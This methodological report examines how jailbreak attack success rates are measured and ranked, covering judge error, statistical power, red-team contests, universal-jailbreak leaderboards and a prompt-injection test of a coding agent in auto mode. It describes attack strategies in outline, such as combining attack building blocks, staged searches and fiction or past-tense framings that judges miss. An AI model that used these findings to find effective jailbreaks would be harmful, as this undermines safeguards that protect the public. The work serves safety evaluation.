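Trained classifiers tend to fail on responses unlike those they learned from. The classifier in the table marked none of DeepInception's 150 cases as successes, while the language model marked 56. The classifier's developers had earlier noticed that it marked some responses containing only placeholder or end-of-text markers as harmful, and they had to filter these out.

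Language models can follow the meaning of a response better, but their verdicts depend on the model and its instructions. According to *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters can agree with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of responses and still underreport jailbreak success more than twentyfold. They tended to label compliant responses as evasions, especially when the request was framed as fiction or put in the past tense. On one set of responses, their labels gave a success rate of 0.0%, where larger judges and people found substantial compliance. High overall agreement hid the problem because most responses were refusals, which are easy to judge. Counting how often a judge uses each label can help reveal the problem, since a judge that never labels a response as compliant may be unable to detect compliance.

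Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the responses in the table, so their comparison shows that the judges disagree but can't show which one is right. The language model used as a judge had also generated the persuasive prompts for PAP, so some of the responses it judged were to its own prompts. In a separate experiment, the researchers sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of 50 plain requests. Word matching counted at least one response as a success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the language model for 50%. One of the researchers read the responses informally and got about 42%, closest to the language model's figure.

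### Human labels as the reference

Researchers usually check automated judges against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. Nine reviewers labelled 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark, and their verdicts had a reliability of 0.88. Only one person labelled each of the rest. Timm and colleagues had two people independently label a fifth of their 600 responses. Their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

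Timm and colleagues then had reviewers relabel the 84 responses on which the automated judge and the human label disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. The reviewers overturned the human label in 18 cases. This check probably made the labels more accurate, but it could only improve the judge's apparent performance, because nobody rechecked the 516 responses on which the judge and the human label agreed, even though both could have been wrong.

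Some disagreements come from different definitions of success. Timm and colleagues required specific guidance that an attacker could act on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counted a response as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if the instructions would not work. Malicious code that doesn't run could therefore count as a success under the audit's definition but a failure under Timm and colleagues' stricter one. The audit's definition is reasonable for testing whether a model follows its rules, while the stricter one is more relevant to the risk of a real attack. Treating the two as the same would confuse a difference in the true rate being measured with judge error.

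### Verdicts and graded scores

A yes-or-no verdict treats a vague hint and a complete set of instructions alike if both pass the threshold. Graded scores keep more of the difference. StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, asks a judge whether the response is a refusal, and then how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, each from 1 to 5. A response rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which turns the scale back into a verdict.

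Two systems can have the same average score but different ASRs. If every response from one system scores 0.4, below the threshold for success, its ASR is 0%. If another system refuses 60% of requests and answers the rest perfectly, its average is also 0.4, but its ASR is 40%. Which system is more dangerous depends on whether many partial answers help an attacker as much as a few complete ones. For weapons instructions, the complete answers are probably worse, unless the attacker can piece the partial ones together.

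MLCommons scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other measures how much it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale is a violation. A response that condemns an attack but explains how to carry it out therefore counts as a violation, as does one that endorses the attack without giving practical help. Keeping both scores shows whether the response failed by endorsing the harm, helping with it, or both.

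Reviewers agreed less on the graded scores (reliability of 0.54 for acceptance and 0.63 for practical help) than on the final verdict (0.88). Two reviewers can give different scores and still reach the same verdict, for instance if one gives a 2 for acceptance and the other gives a 2 for practical help. Graded scores are useful for understanding failures, but small differences in average scores may come from the judge or the reviewers rather than the systems.

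### How judge errors change the rate

Two error rates describe a judge's effect on an ASR. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If an attacker makes one attempt on each of $n$ base prompts and the true rate is $\alpha$, there will be about $\alpha n$ real successes, of which the judge counts $\text{TPR} \times \alpha n$. It also wrongly counts $\text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)n$ of the failures. Adding these and dividing by $n$ gives the expected ASR:

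$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a gap between two equally vulnerable systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The error rates in this table are the ones their figures imply, with 1,000 responses from each system:

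| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 76% |
| FPR | 30% | 16% |
| Real successes counted, out of 500 | 450 | 380 |
| Failures counted as successes, out of 500 | 150 | 80 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured ASR | 60% | 46% |

The entire 14-point difference that makes System D look much safer comes from the judge. Using the same judge for both systems, with equal accuracy on each, didn't prevent this, because accuracy counts false successes and missed successes alike.

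Something similar may have happened in a 2024 paper in which Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the same jailbreak with two judges. Its ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the order. The models are long out of date, and the rates don't show which judge was right, but they show that changing the judge can change which system looks safer. The paper also gave a reason why a judge's errors might depend on the system. Both kinds of judge often mistook the distinctive safe responses of an older model, Claude 2.1, for harmful compliance, but they rarely made this mistake with other models.

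Judge errors may also explain why ASRs fell in Mazeika and colleagues' tests as the target model generated more text. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect this because adding text to the end of a harmful response should rarely make it harmless.

### Why low rates are harder to measure

False positives matter more when real successes are rare, since there are many more failures for the judge to misread. This table applies a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3% to 10,000 responses at different true rates:

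| True rate | Real successes counted | False successes counted | Measured ASR | Share of counted successes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 150 | 46.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 900 | 270 | 11.7% | 23% |
| 1% | 90 | 297 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 300 | 3.1% | 97% |

If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is almost 4%, and about three quarters of the counted successes are false. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would still score 3.1%, so the judge's errors would hide most of a tenfold reduction in successful attacks.

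*Escaping Alignment* (2026) judged the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weights model, in three ways and got success rates of 4.4%, 0.3% and 0.12%. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all the successes that one judge counted were false. Its false positive rate on those prompts was about 1.4%, which is low for ordinary purposes, but real successes were much rarer.

A low published ASR limits how many false positives there can be, because they count toward it. GPT-6.2 Astra's ASR on Gray Swan's chemical weapons test was 1.4%, so the judge's FPR on those responses was probably not much above 1.4%. The ASR alone doesn't show how many of the counted successes were real.

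### Correcting for the judge

If a tester knows the two error rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.50$ for System C and $(0.46-0.16)/(0.76-0.16)=0.50$ for System D. The correction removes the false gap because it uses each system's own error rates. Using one pair of rates for both would leave a gap.

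The correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the responses being tested, and in the MLCommons benchmark they didn't. Checked against human labels, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of violating responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. A judge with these error rates should report an ASR of at least 37.9%, even for a system that never fails. But the benchmark's measured rates were 11.1% for plain prompts and 18.7% under attack. Correcting the 18.7% figure gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible.

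The most likely explanation is that the responses used to check the judge were unlike those in the benchmark. The check used 859 responses to 15 base prompts, while the benchmark used 264 base prompts, a different set of systems and two attacks missing from the check. MLCommons warns readers not to treat its absolute rates as precise, but argues that the judge was stable enough for relative grades, which compare each system with a reference system. That argument is only partly convincing, because false positives do not cancel out in a ratio. With the judge from the table above, a reference system with a true rate of 2% would have a measured rate of about 4.7%, and a second system with a true rate of 6% would have a measured rate of about 8.2%. The benchmark would grade the second system "Poor" on its true rate, three times the reference, but "Fair" on its measured rate, only 1.7 times the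 reference.

Even suitable error rates are only estimates, and the correction magnifies sampling error. With the MLCommons error rates, a margin of error of 2 points in the ASR would become more than 4 points in the corrected rate, before counting uncertainty in the error rates. If the TPR and FPR are nearly equal, the denominator approaches zero and the result is useless. The formula is for single attempts. For an any-of-K rate, a tester needs the error rates of the whole procedure, including how it selects among the K responses.

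*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the share of counted successes that people confirm. This removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones that the judge missed. The correction is therefore more useful for showing that an attack is overrated than for showing that a system is safe.

### How accurate current judges are

Timm and colleagues give one of the few recent breakdowns of judge error by target system. Their judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score whether a response complied, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass all three thresholds to count. These are the judge's errors after the human review:

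| Target model | Failures marked as successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0.0%) | No successes in sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | No successes in sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The judge's errors on Gemini and Grok were similar, so it probably didn't favour either of them much. But its high miss rate may have caused the researchers to overlook some "universal" jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as those that succeed on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. A jailbreak that worked every time on Gemini would have a measured success rate of about 75% on average, so it could easily fall below that threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, the average would be 67%. The researchers still found universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3,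 so the miss rate must vary between attacks.

The real miss rate could be even higher, because the researchers deliberately balanced the Gemini and Grok samples between responses the judge had flagged and those it had not. In the Gemini sample, 64 of the 68 flagged responses and 21 of the 104 unflagged ones were real successes. If the judge flagged only 10% of Gemini's responses in a full test and these proportions held, it would miss about two thirds of the real successes. Testers who select a sample by the judge's verdicts therefore have to reweight the results before using the correction.

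For the Claude and GPT models, the sample contained no real successes, so the judge's miss rate for them is unknown. Three of the four models in the report's main results (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5) were not in the sample. The sample is too limited to support Timm and colleagues' general conclusion that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models, though any plausible error may well be too small to erase the large differences they found.

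Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges in common use on two sets of human-labelled responses and found clear differences between them. Five of the six ran on the same language model, an uncensored one that would not refuse to grade harmful text. The best judge was JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On a mixed set of 400 responses, it was 92.3% accurate, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. JADES and this set came from the same research, which could have given JADES an advantage, but it also came first on the other set.

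That other set has 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successes. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on it, while calling every response a failure would be 77.9% accurate. Only 64.7% of the successes it counted were real. Mu's figures imply that it found 55 of the real successes, missed 18 and counted 30 failures as successes. Its measured rate was 26%, not far from the human rate of 22%, because many of the errors cancelled out, which might not happen on another system.

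*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic about automated judges. It collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open-weights models under five attacks, counting repeated plain requests as an attack. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them that way. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy on plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Agreement among several judges did not guarantee a correct verdict either, since they were almost unanimous but wrong for some harmful behaviours.

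The audit tested judges only on responses that a first judge had already marked as unsafe. This left out the ordinary refusals that most judges classify easily, so the audit's conclusion that judges are only slightly better than a coin flip is too broad. The test is still important for attacks like Best-of-N, which need only one response to be marked as unsafe. In one of the audit's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest afterwards.

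*MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-message attacks, also compared automated judges with people across five target models. Llama Guard marked many harmless responses as unsafe. A GPT judge did so far less often, but its agreement with people was especially low on the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30% on DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

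To rule out judge error as the cause of a gap between two systems, a tester needs human labels for responses from both, including responses the judge marked as failures. Small samples are enough for large gaps but not for rates near zero. Timm and colleagues found no false positives in 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7, but the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to 3.7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% by the same method would take more than 3,800 labelled failures with no false positives.

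## How models are ranked by attack success rate

A ranking lists systems by attack success rate, lowest first, which implies that each system is safer than those below it. That is true only if the rates are comparable and the gaps between them are too large to be explained by chance in which prompts the tester used.

### Conditions for a ranking

Chouldechova and colleagues end their paper with four recommendations for testers who want comparable rates. Applied to a ranking, they become these conditions:

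1. The tester defines what the rate measures, for example with a threat model. "Safest against someone who asks once for help with fraud" can be ranked, but "safest" can't.
2. The true rates are comparable and support the claim that the ranking makes. A table that mixes one-shot and any-of-K rates fails this condition. A score that also rewards answers to harmless requests, like Artificial Analysis' safety index, belongs in a table of its own.
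3. The base prompts are really harmful, so that a system that complies with one has failed by the stated criterion.
4. The tester reports the judge's errors separately for each system and, where relevant, each jailbreak, and corrects the rates if the errors differ much.

Testers can rarely fix these problems afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only one percentage per model can't reanalyse its results either.

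Running "the same attacks" on every system can mean sending identical prompts to each, or applying the same procedure to each and letting it produce different prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, built against the system under test, from transfer attacks, built on one system and then used on another. Suppose a tester tunes a set of prompts until they work on system X and then sends them to X and Y. Y will probably look safer, even if the same amount of tuning against Y would have worked equally well. The ranking is fair only if the tester tunes the attack on every system or on none.

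A model's rank can also depend on the settings used in testing. Many current models can reason at several levels of effort before they answer, and Timm and colleagues note that higher levels generally make a model harder to jailbreak. A model tested at high effort could therefore rank above one tested at medium effort, even if the two are equally robust at the same level.

Rankings also go out of date, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a biosecurity group's regular tests of models from ten developers, using 542 biology prompts written by experts. Most scores barely changed between 6 October and 5 November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This reflects a change in false refusals rather than attack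 success, but a provider that can change one without renaming the model can presumably change the other.

There is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

### When two rates can be put in order

Suppose that a tester sends 300 base prompts to each of two systems, once each. The attack succeeds 9 times against one system and 15 times against the other, giving rates of 3% and 5%. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference between rates $a$ and $b$ is about

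$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 300$, this margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, which is larger than the measured difference of 2 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in favour of the first system to 1 point in favour of the second, so the tester can't say which is safer.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the tester wants to detect a real difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level (statisticians call this 80% power), each system needs about

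$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[a(1-a)+b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2}$$

prompts. For true rates of 3% and 5%, that is about 1,500 prompts per system. With only 300, the test would detect the difference about a quarter of the time.

Testers can compare two systems more reliably if they keep the result for each prompt, because both systems usually face the same list. Only prompts that succeed against one system but not the other help show which is safer. In the example, the published rates are 3% and 5% however much the two sets of successful prompts overlap, but the strength of the evidence depends on the overlap. If all 9 prompts that succeeded against the first system are among the 15 that succeeded against the second, six prompts separate the systems, all in favour of the first. If the systems were equally safe, six such prompts would all favour the same one only 3% of the time, so this would be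 fair evidence that the first is safer. If the two sets have no prompt in common, 24 prompts separate the systems, split 15 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur 31% of the time by chance.

The more systems a table ranks, the more likely it is to show differences that are due to chance. If ten systems all have a true attack success rate of 3% and each is tested on 300 separate prompts, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 1.5% and the highest about 4.5%, so the top-ranked system will look three times as safe as the last. A table of 54 systems has 1,431 pairs. If all 54 systems were equally safe, about 72 of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level.

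Grouping systems into tiers avoids many false distinctions. MLCommons' five grades, for example, are meant partly to keep small evaluation errors from changing the result. A system near a boundary can still change grade by chance, so a tier needs a margin of error just as a rank does.

### Why repeated runs are not independent tests

These calculations count each prompt once. Many tests, especially of AI agents, instead use a few scenarios and run each several times. Ten runs of one scenario show how reliably the attack works in that scenario, but not how well it works in scenarios the tester didn't include.

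Let $n$ be the number of scenarios, $m$ the number of runs of each, and $p$ the chance of success in a given scenario. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of $p$ from one scenario to another, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{nm}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The first shrinks only with more scenarios.

Systems A and B, the hypothetical pair whose rates crossed as the number of attempts grew, show how much this can matter. Suppose each is tested ten times on each of 72 scenarios. Every scenario has a 5% chance of success against A, so $\tau^2$ is zero and the 720 runs are equivalent to 720 independent tests. The standard error of A's rate is 0.8 points. Against B, a tenth of the scenarios succeed 90% of the time and the rest never do. The standard error of B's rate is 3.2 points, about what 80 independent tests would give. A tester who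 treated B's runs as 720 independent tests would calculate 1.1 points, a third of the correct figure.

Prompts that differ only in wording cause the same problem, because a system that refuses one will probably refuse the others. For a ranking, 720 different scenarios run once each are usually more useful than 72 run ten times each. Repeated runs still help measure any-of-K rates and show whether an attack works reliably.

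### A fixed private test set

Gray Swan applies one set of tests to a large number of models. It launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on Tuesday 1 December 2026, going by the account of Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The company's researchers write the tests, run each new release on them and publish every result. Two of the 17 tests measure how well safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons, using jailbreaks of one or several messages. These are the results in the newest reports that include them, as the chance of a break within one attempt:

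| Model | Report date | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but some gaps need far more evidence than others. If the measured rates are the true ones, distinguishing Astra from Neon on chemical misuse with 80% power would take about 290 independent attempts per model. Distinguishing Astra from Sol would take about 3,500 on chemical misuse and more than 29,000 on biological misuse. Showing that both OpenAI models are more robust than Neon is therefore much easier than showing which of the two is safer.

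Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. A developer whose model had trained on the prompts could get a low rate without making the model any harder to attack in general. But outsiders then can't check the prompts as Chouldechova and colleagues did when they read Chu and colleagues' "harmful" requests and found that many were harmless. Readers of a private test have to trust the tester on the third condition for a ranking. Giving independent reviewers confidential access would be a reasonable compromise.

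A fixed set of attacks also becomes less informative over time. Gray Swan takes attacks from its public competitions, and developers may since have trained their newer models to resist attacks of that kind. If an old attack fails against a new model, that is weak evidence about what a person could do to the model in an afternoon. The comparison can also favour models released later if contestants developed the attacks against particular earlier models, because the attacks suit those models' weaknesses and are only reused on the later ones.

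### Human attackers who adapt

In Gray Swan's competitions, held on a platform called the Arena, contestants see each response and change their approach. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, which covered 24 models, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so these rates don't measure the chance that a determined person eventually succeeds. A contestant who breaks one model on the 300th message and another on the ninth has succeeded against both, but the resulting rates are 0.3% and 11%, close to the two ends of the November range. The first model is harder to break, and the extra work might deter some attackers. But the share of contestants who eventually break each model would be a better guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

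Rates from a contest also depend on who takes part and how they divide their effort. Gray Swan publishes one set of Arena totals covering 26 models, 4,508 red teamers and 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, broke any model, but they did so 157,308 times, an average of 133 each. The overall rate of 2.8% per message combines their attempts with those of the people who never succeeded. If the skilled participants send more of their messages to one model than to another, that model's rate will be higher even if the two are equally robust. Gray Swan keeps the models anonymous during its contests, so participants can't choose by name, but they can still move towards whichever model seems weakest.

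Comparing contests held at different times is harder still, because both the models and the people attacking them change. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports what the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said had changed since its first contest in September 2024. Most of the targets then were chatbots. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, although clever contestants could usually break them within about a day. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. Models have since become much more robust, and attacks on AI agents take more technical skill to set up. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models.

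A smaller or less suitable pool of attackers would lower the success rate even if the models stayed the same. Larger prizes could raise it. An indirect prompt injection contest that began in October 2026 offered $300,000. A fair comparison over time would include an older model in each new contest, so that the same people attack the old and new models under the same rules.

Kahn reports that the Arena's public contests use models with their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for laboratories, sometimes on unguarded models, with vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. Rates from the two kinds of contest don't belong in one table. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of the October prizes. Ranking its own paying clients gives Gray Swan a conflict of interest,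 which doesn't make its results wrong but does make outside checks more valuable.

Fixed tests and human attackers are best used together. A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, so a difference between two rates is easier to attribute to the models. Human attackers can find weaknesses that the test doesn't cover. If a model has the lowest attack success rate on the fixed test but human attackers break it quickly, the test has probably missed the attacks that matter most.

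### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard ranks models by the estimated dollar cost to an attacker of finding one universal jailbreak in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks. The attacker can then reuse that jailbreak for new requests.

Timm and colleagues assembled their attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand. Running all 1,500 on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so they tested in three stages:

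1. Every combination faced eight requests in each of the five domains, and went forward in a domain if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that domain and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced the domain's full set of 72 requests, and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%.

This saves a great deal of money and loses few strong jailbreaks. A combination with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage. These are the results from July 2026:

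| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The figures above $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and are lower bounds. The researchers found no universal jailbreak on either model, so the estimate is the least that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend to find one, if one exists. The true cost could be far higher and could differ greatly between the two models, so the leaderboard doesn't show which model is safer.

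The gap between these two models and the other two is much better supported. Finding none in 1,000 random combinations suggests that fewer than about 0.4% would work, while 1.8% worked on Gemini and 6.3% on Grok. The order of Gemini and Grok also looks reasonably secure, since their 95% intervals are roughly 1.1% to 2.8% and 5.0% to 8.0%. But many of the combinations share building blocks, so they are not fully independent and the real intervals are probably wider.

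*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly right. Timm and colleagues ran the first stage at medium reasoning effort for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and at high effort for Grok and Gemini, and they allowed Gemini much shorter responses than the other three. Neither difference can account for the gap between the models, because lower effort generally makes a model easier to jailbreak, and shorter responses can't explain why Gemini gave more harmful answers.

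Unlike a plain success rate, the unit shows how hard an attack is to find, in terms that bear on whether an attacker would bother. But the 75% threshold can hide a weak model. If every combination succeeded on half of the requests to a model, no jailbreak would count as universal, and the leaderboard would place the model alongside the most robust ones despite its 50% attack success rate. The average success rates that Timm and colleagues publish next to the costs would reveal such a model.

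The dollar amounts also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. Timm and colleagues say the amounts indicate relative difficulty, not a price, for anyone else. Skill makes a large difference. The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random ones. An attacker who knows what tends to work would need only one or two tries on Grok. The two models ranked in the same order under both searches, which is better support for the ranking than either set of costs.

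None of the 1,500 combinations adapts to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard therefore identifies weak models well but is much less informative about how robust the strongest models are. FAR.AI likewise presents it as a minimum standard that a secure model should pass easily.

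FAR.AI also argues that rankings leave out part of the overall risk. An attacker refused by one model can try another, so if several can give the same dangerous help, what attackers can get depends largely on the cheapest one to break. On this view, raising the lower bound on the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 would do little for public safety while Grok cost $58 to break. The argument is convincing when the models are about equally capable, but weaker when the best-protected model can give much more dangerous help, because a less capable model is then a poor substitute.

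### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures expert time, the time skilled people need to find a jailbreak. Expert time includes work that a count of attempts leaves out, such as reading the replies, thinking of a new approach and building tools. It also suits an attacker who adapts. A model that takes an expert ten hours to jailbreak is a harder target than one that takes ten minutes, even if the expert eventually succeeds against both.

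The drawback is that each measurement takes a lot of work, so there are few of them. Suppose that one team breaks model X after 10 hours and model Y after 30. If the two models were equally robust and the team's chance of success were the same in every hour, one model would still take at least three times as long to break as the other in half of such comparisons. One break per model can be enough to rank a model that lasts days above one that lasts minutes, but it is weak evidence for ranking Y above X.

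An hour of expert work can also achieve more in one test than in another. An expert who has already broken X may have learned something that helps against Y, which makes the model tested second look weaker. Testers can reduce this effect by having half of their experts start with each model. Better tools also let experts do more in an hour. If an AI assistant now does in an hour what took an expert a day last year, a model that still takes ten hours to break has become more robust, although its score hasn't changed.

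A test that ends without a break gives only a lower bound on the breaking time, as with FAR.AI's costs. Under the same assumption of a constant chance of success, ten hours without a break are compatible with an average breaking time of little more than three hours. A table that lists "more than 10 hours" for one model and "12 hours" for another therefore gives no reason to rank either first.

### The fall from normal to attacked performance

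A system's success rate under attack combines two weaknesses: its readiness to answer plain harmful requests, and the extra harm that jailbreaks draw out of it. MLCommons separates them with a measure called the Resilience Gap. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share of safe responses under attack. In terms of attack success rates,

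$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{ASR}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{plain}}.$$

In the later v1.0 benchmark, the average rate was 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% under jailbreaks, a gap of 7.6 points. Developers can use the plain rate and the gap to decide what to fix. A system with a high plain rate and a small gap needs better refusal training or filters for ordinary requests, while one with a low plain rate and a large gap needs protection against jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a system.

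Ranking systems' safety by the gap can be very misleading. If one system goes from 40% to 45% under attack and another goes from 1% to 10%, their gaps are 5 and 9 points. The first would rank as more resilient, although the second is far safer with or without a jailbreak. The gap is useful only alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

It does have one real advantage over a ratio of rates. If the judge has the same error rates on plain and attacked responses, its false positives appear in both rates and cancel in the subtraction:

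$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gap}] = (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times(\text{true gap}).$$

A judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3% would report 87% of the true gap for every system, so the ranking would not change. Goel and colleagues use the same judge before and under attack, but its error rates may still differ between the two, because jailbreaks can change the form of the responses, as translation attacks do. If the rates differ, the measured gap includes some of the judge's error as well as the system's weakness.

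Sampling error is also a bigger problem for gaps than for rates. Each gap combines the sampling error of two rates, and a comparison of two systems' gaps combines the error of four. Goel and colleagues did not intend this first version to rank vendors. They tested only open-weights models and reported the results without names.

### When the measured rate is zero

Whatever the unit, an attack success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested. One example is a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in "auto mode", where it acts without asking its user to approve every step. This makes prompt injection more dangerous. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in this mode and found an attack success rate of 0.00%.

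On 26 August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on the same model in the same mode. It worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five. Crosley notes that Rehberger described these as small samples, not a general success rate.

The two decimal places in "0.00%" imply more precision than the evaluation has. If the 72 scenarios are independent samples of what attackers might do, and repeated runs add little information, a true rate of $\alpha$ would produce no successes with probability $(1-\alpha)^{72}$. This probability is 5% when $\alpha$ is about 4%, so the evaluation can't rule out a true rate that high. Treating the 720 runs as independent would lower the limit to 0.4%, but this is valid only if the chance of success hardly varies between scenarios. That is unlikely when some attacks work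 much better than others against a given system.

Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode also tested people. According to Simon Willison, 1,053 paid testers each had one ordinary permission request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the testing company recorded whether they approved it. Each person contributed one observation, so the sample of human reviewers was large, even if the number of different commands was small.

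Rehberger's samples are tiny, but sampling error can't explain the difference. Three successes in five runs give a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%, and even the lower end is well above 4%. More plausibly, the two tests measured different true rates. The evaluation estimated how often attacks like those in its 72 scenarios succeed, while Rehberger looked for an attack that worked on this particular target and then measured how reliably it did so. An attacker who can search this way doesn't pick scenarios at random and needs only one reliable attack.

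Neither figure is enough to rank Claude Code against a rival. A rival that also scored zero on the 72 scenarios would tie with it, and a rival that nobody had attacked as persistently as Rehberger attacked Claude Code would look safer than it was. To compare them, a tester would have to run the same scenarios on both agents and give equally skilled attackers the same amount of time to find a new attack on each.

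## What a safeguard model does to a system's rate

Suppose that someone sends a chat service a jailbreak meant to produce a phishing email. An input screen, often a safeguard model, reads the request first and may block it. If the request gets through, the generative model may refuse or comply. If it complies, an output screen reads the answer and may replace it with a refusal. The attacker gets the email only if all three layers fail, so the system's attack success rate is a product of three probabilities:

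$$\text{ASR} = \Pr(\text{pass input}) \times \Pr(\text{comply} \mid \text{pass input}) \times \Pr(\text{pass output} \mid \text{pass input and comply}).$$

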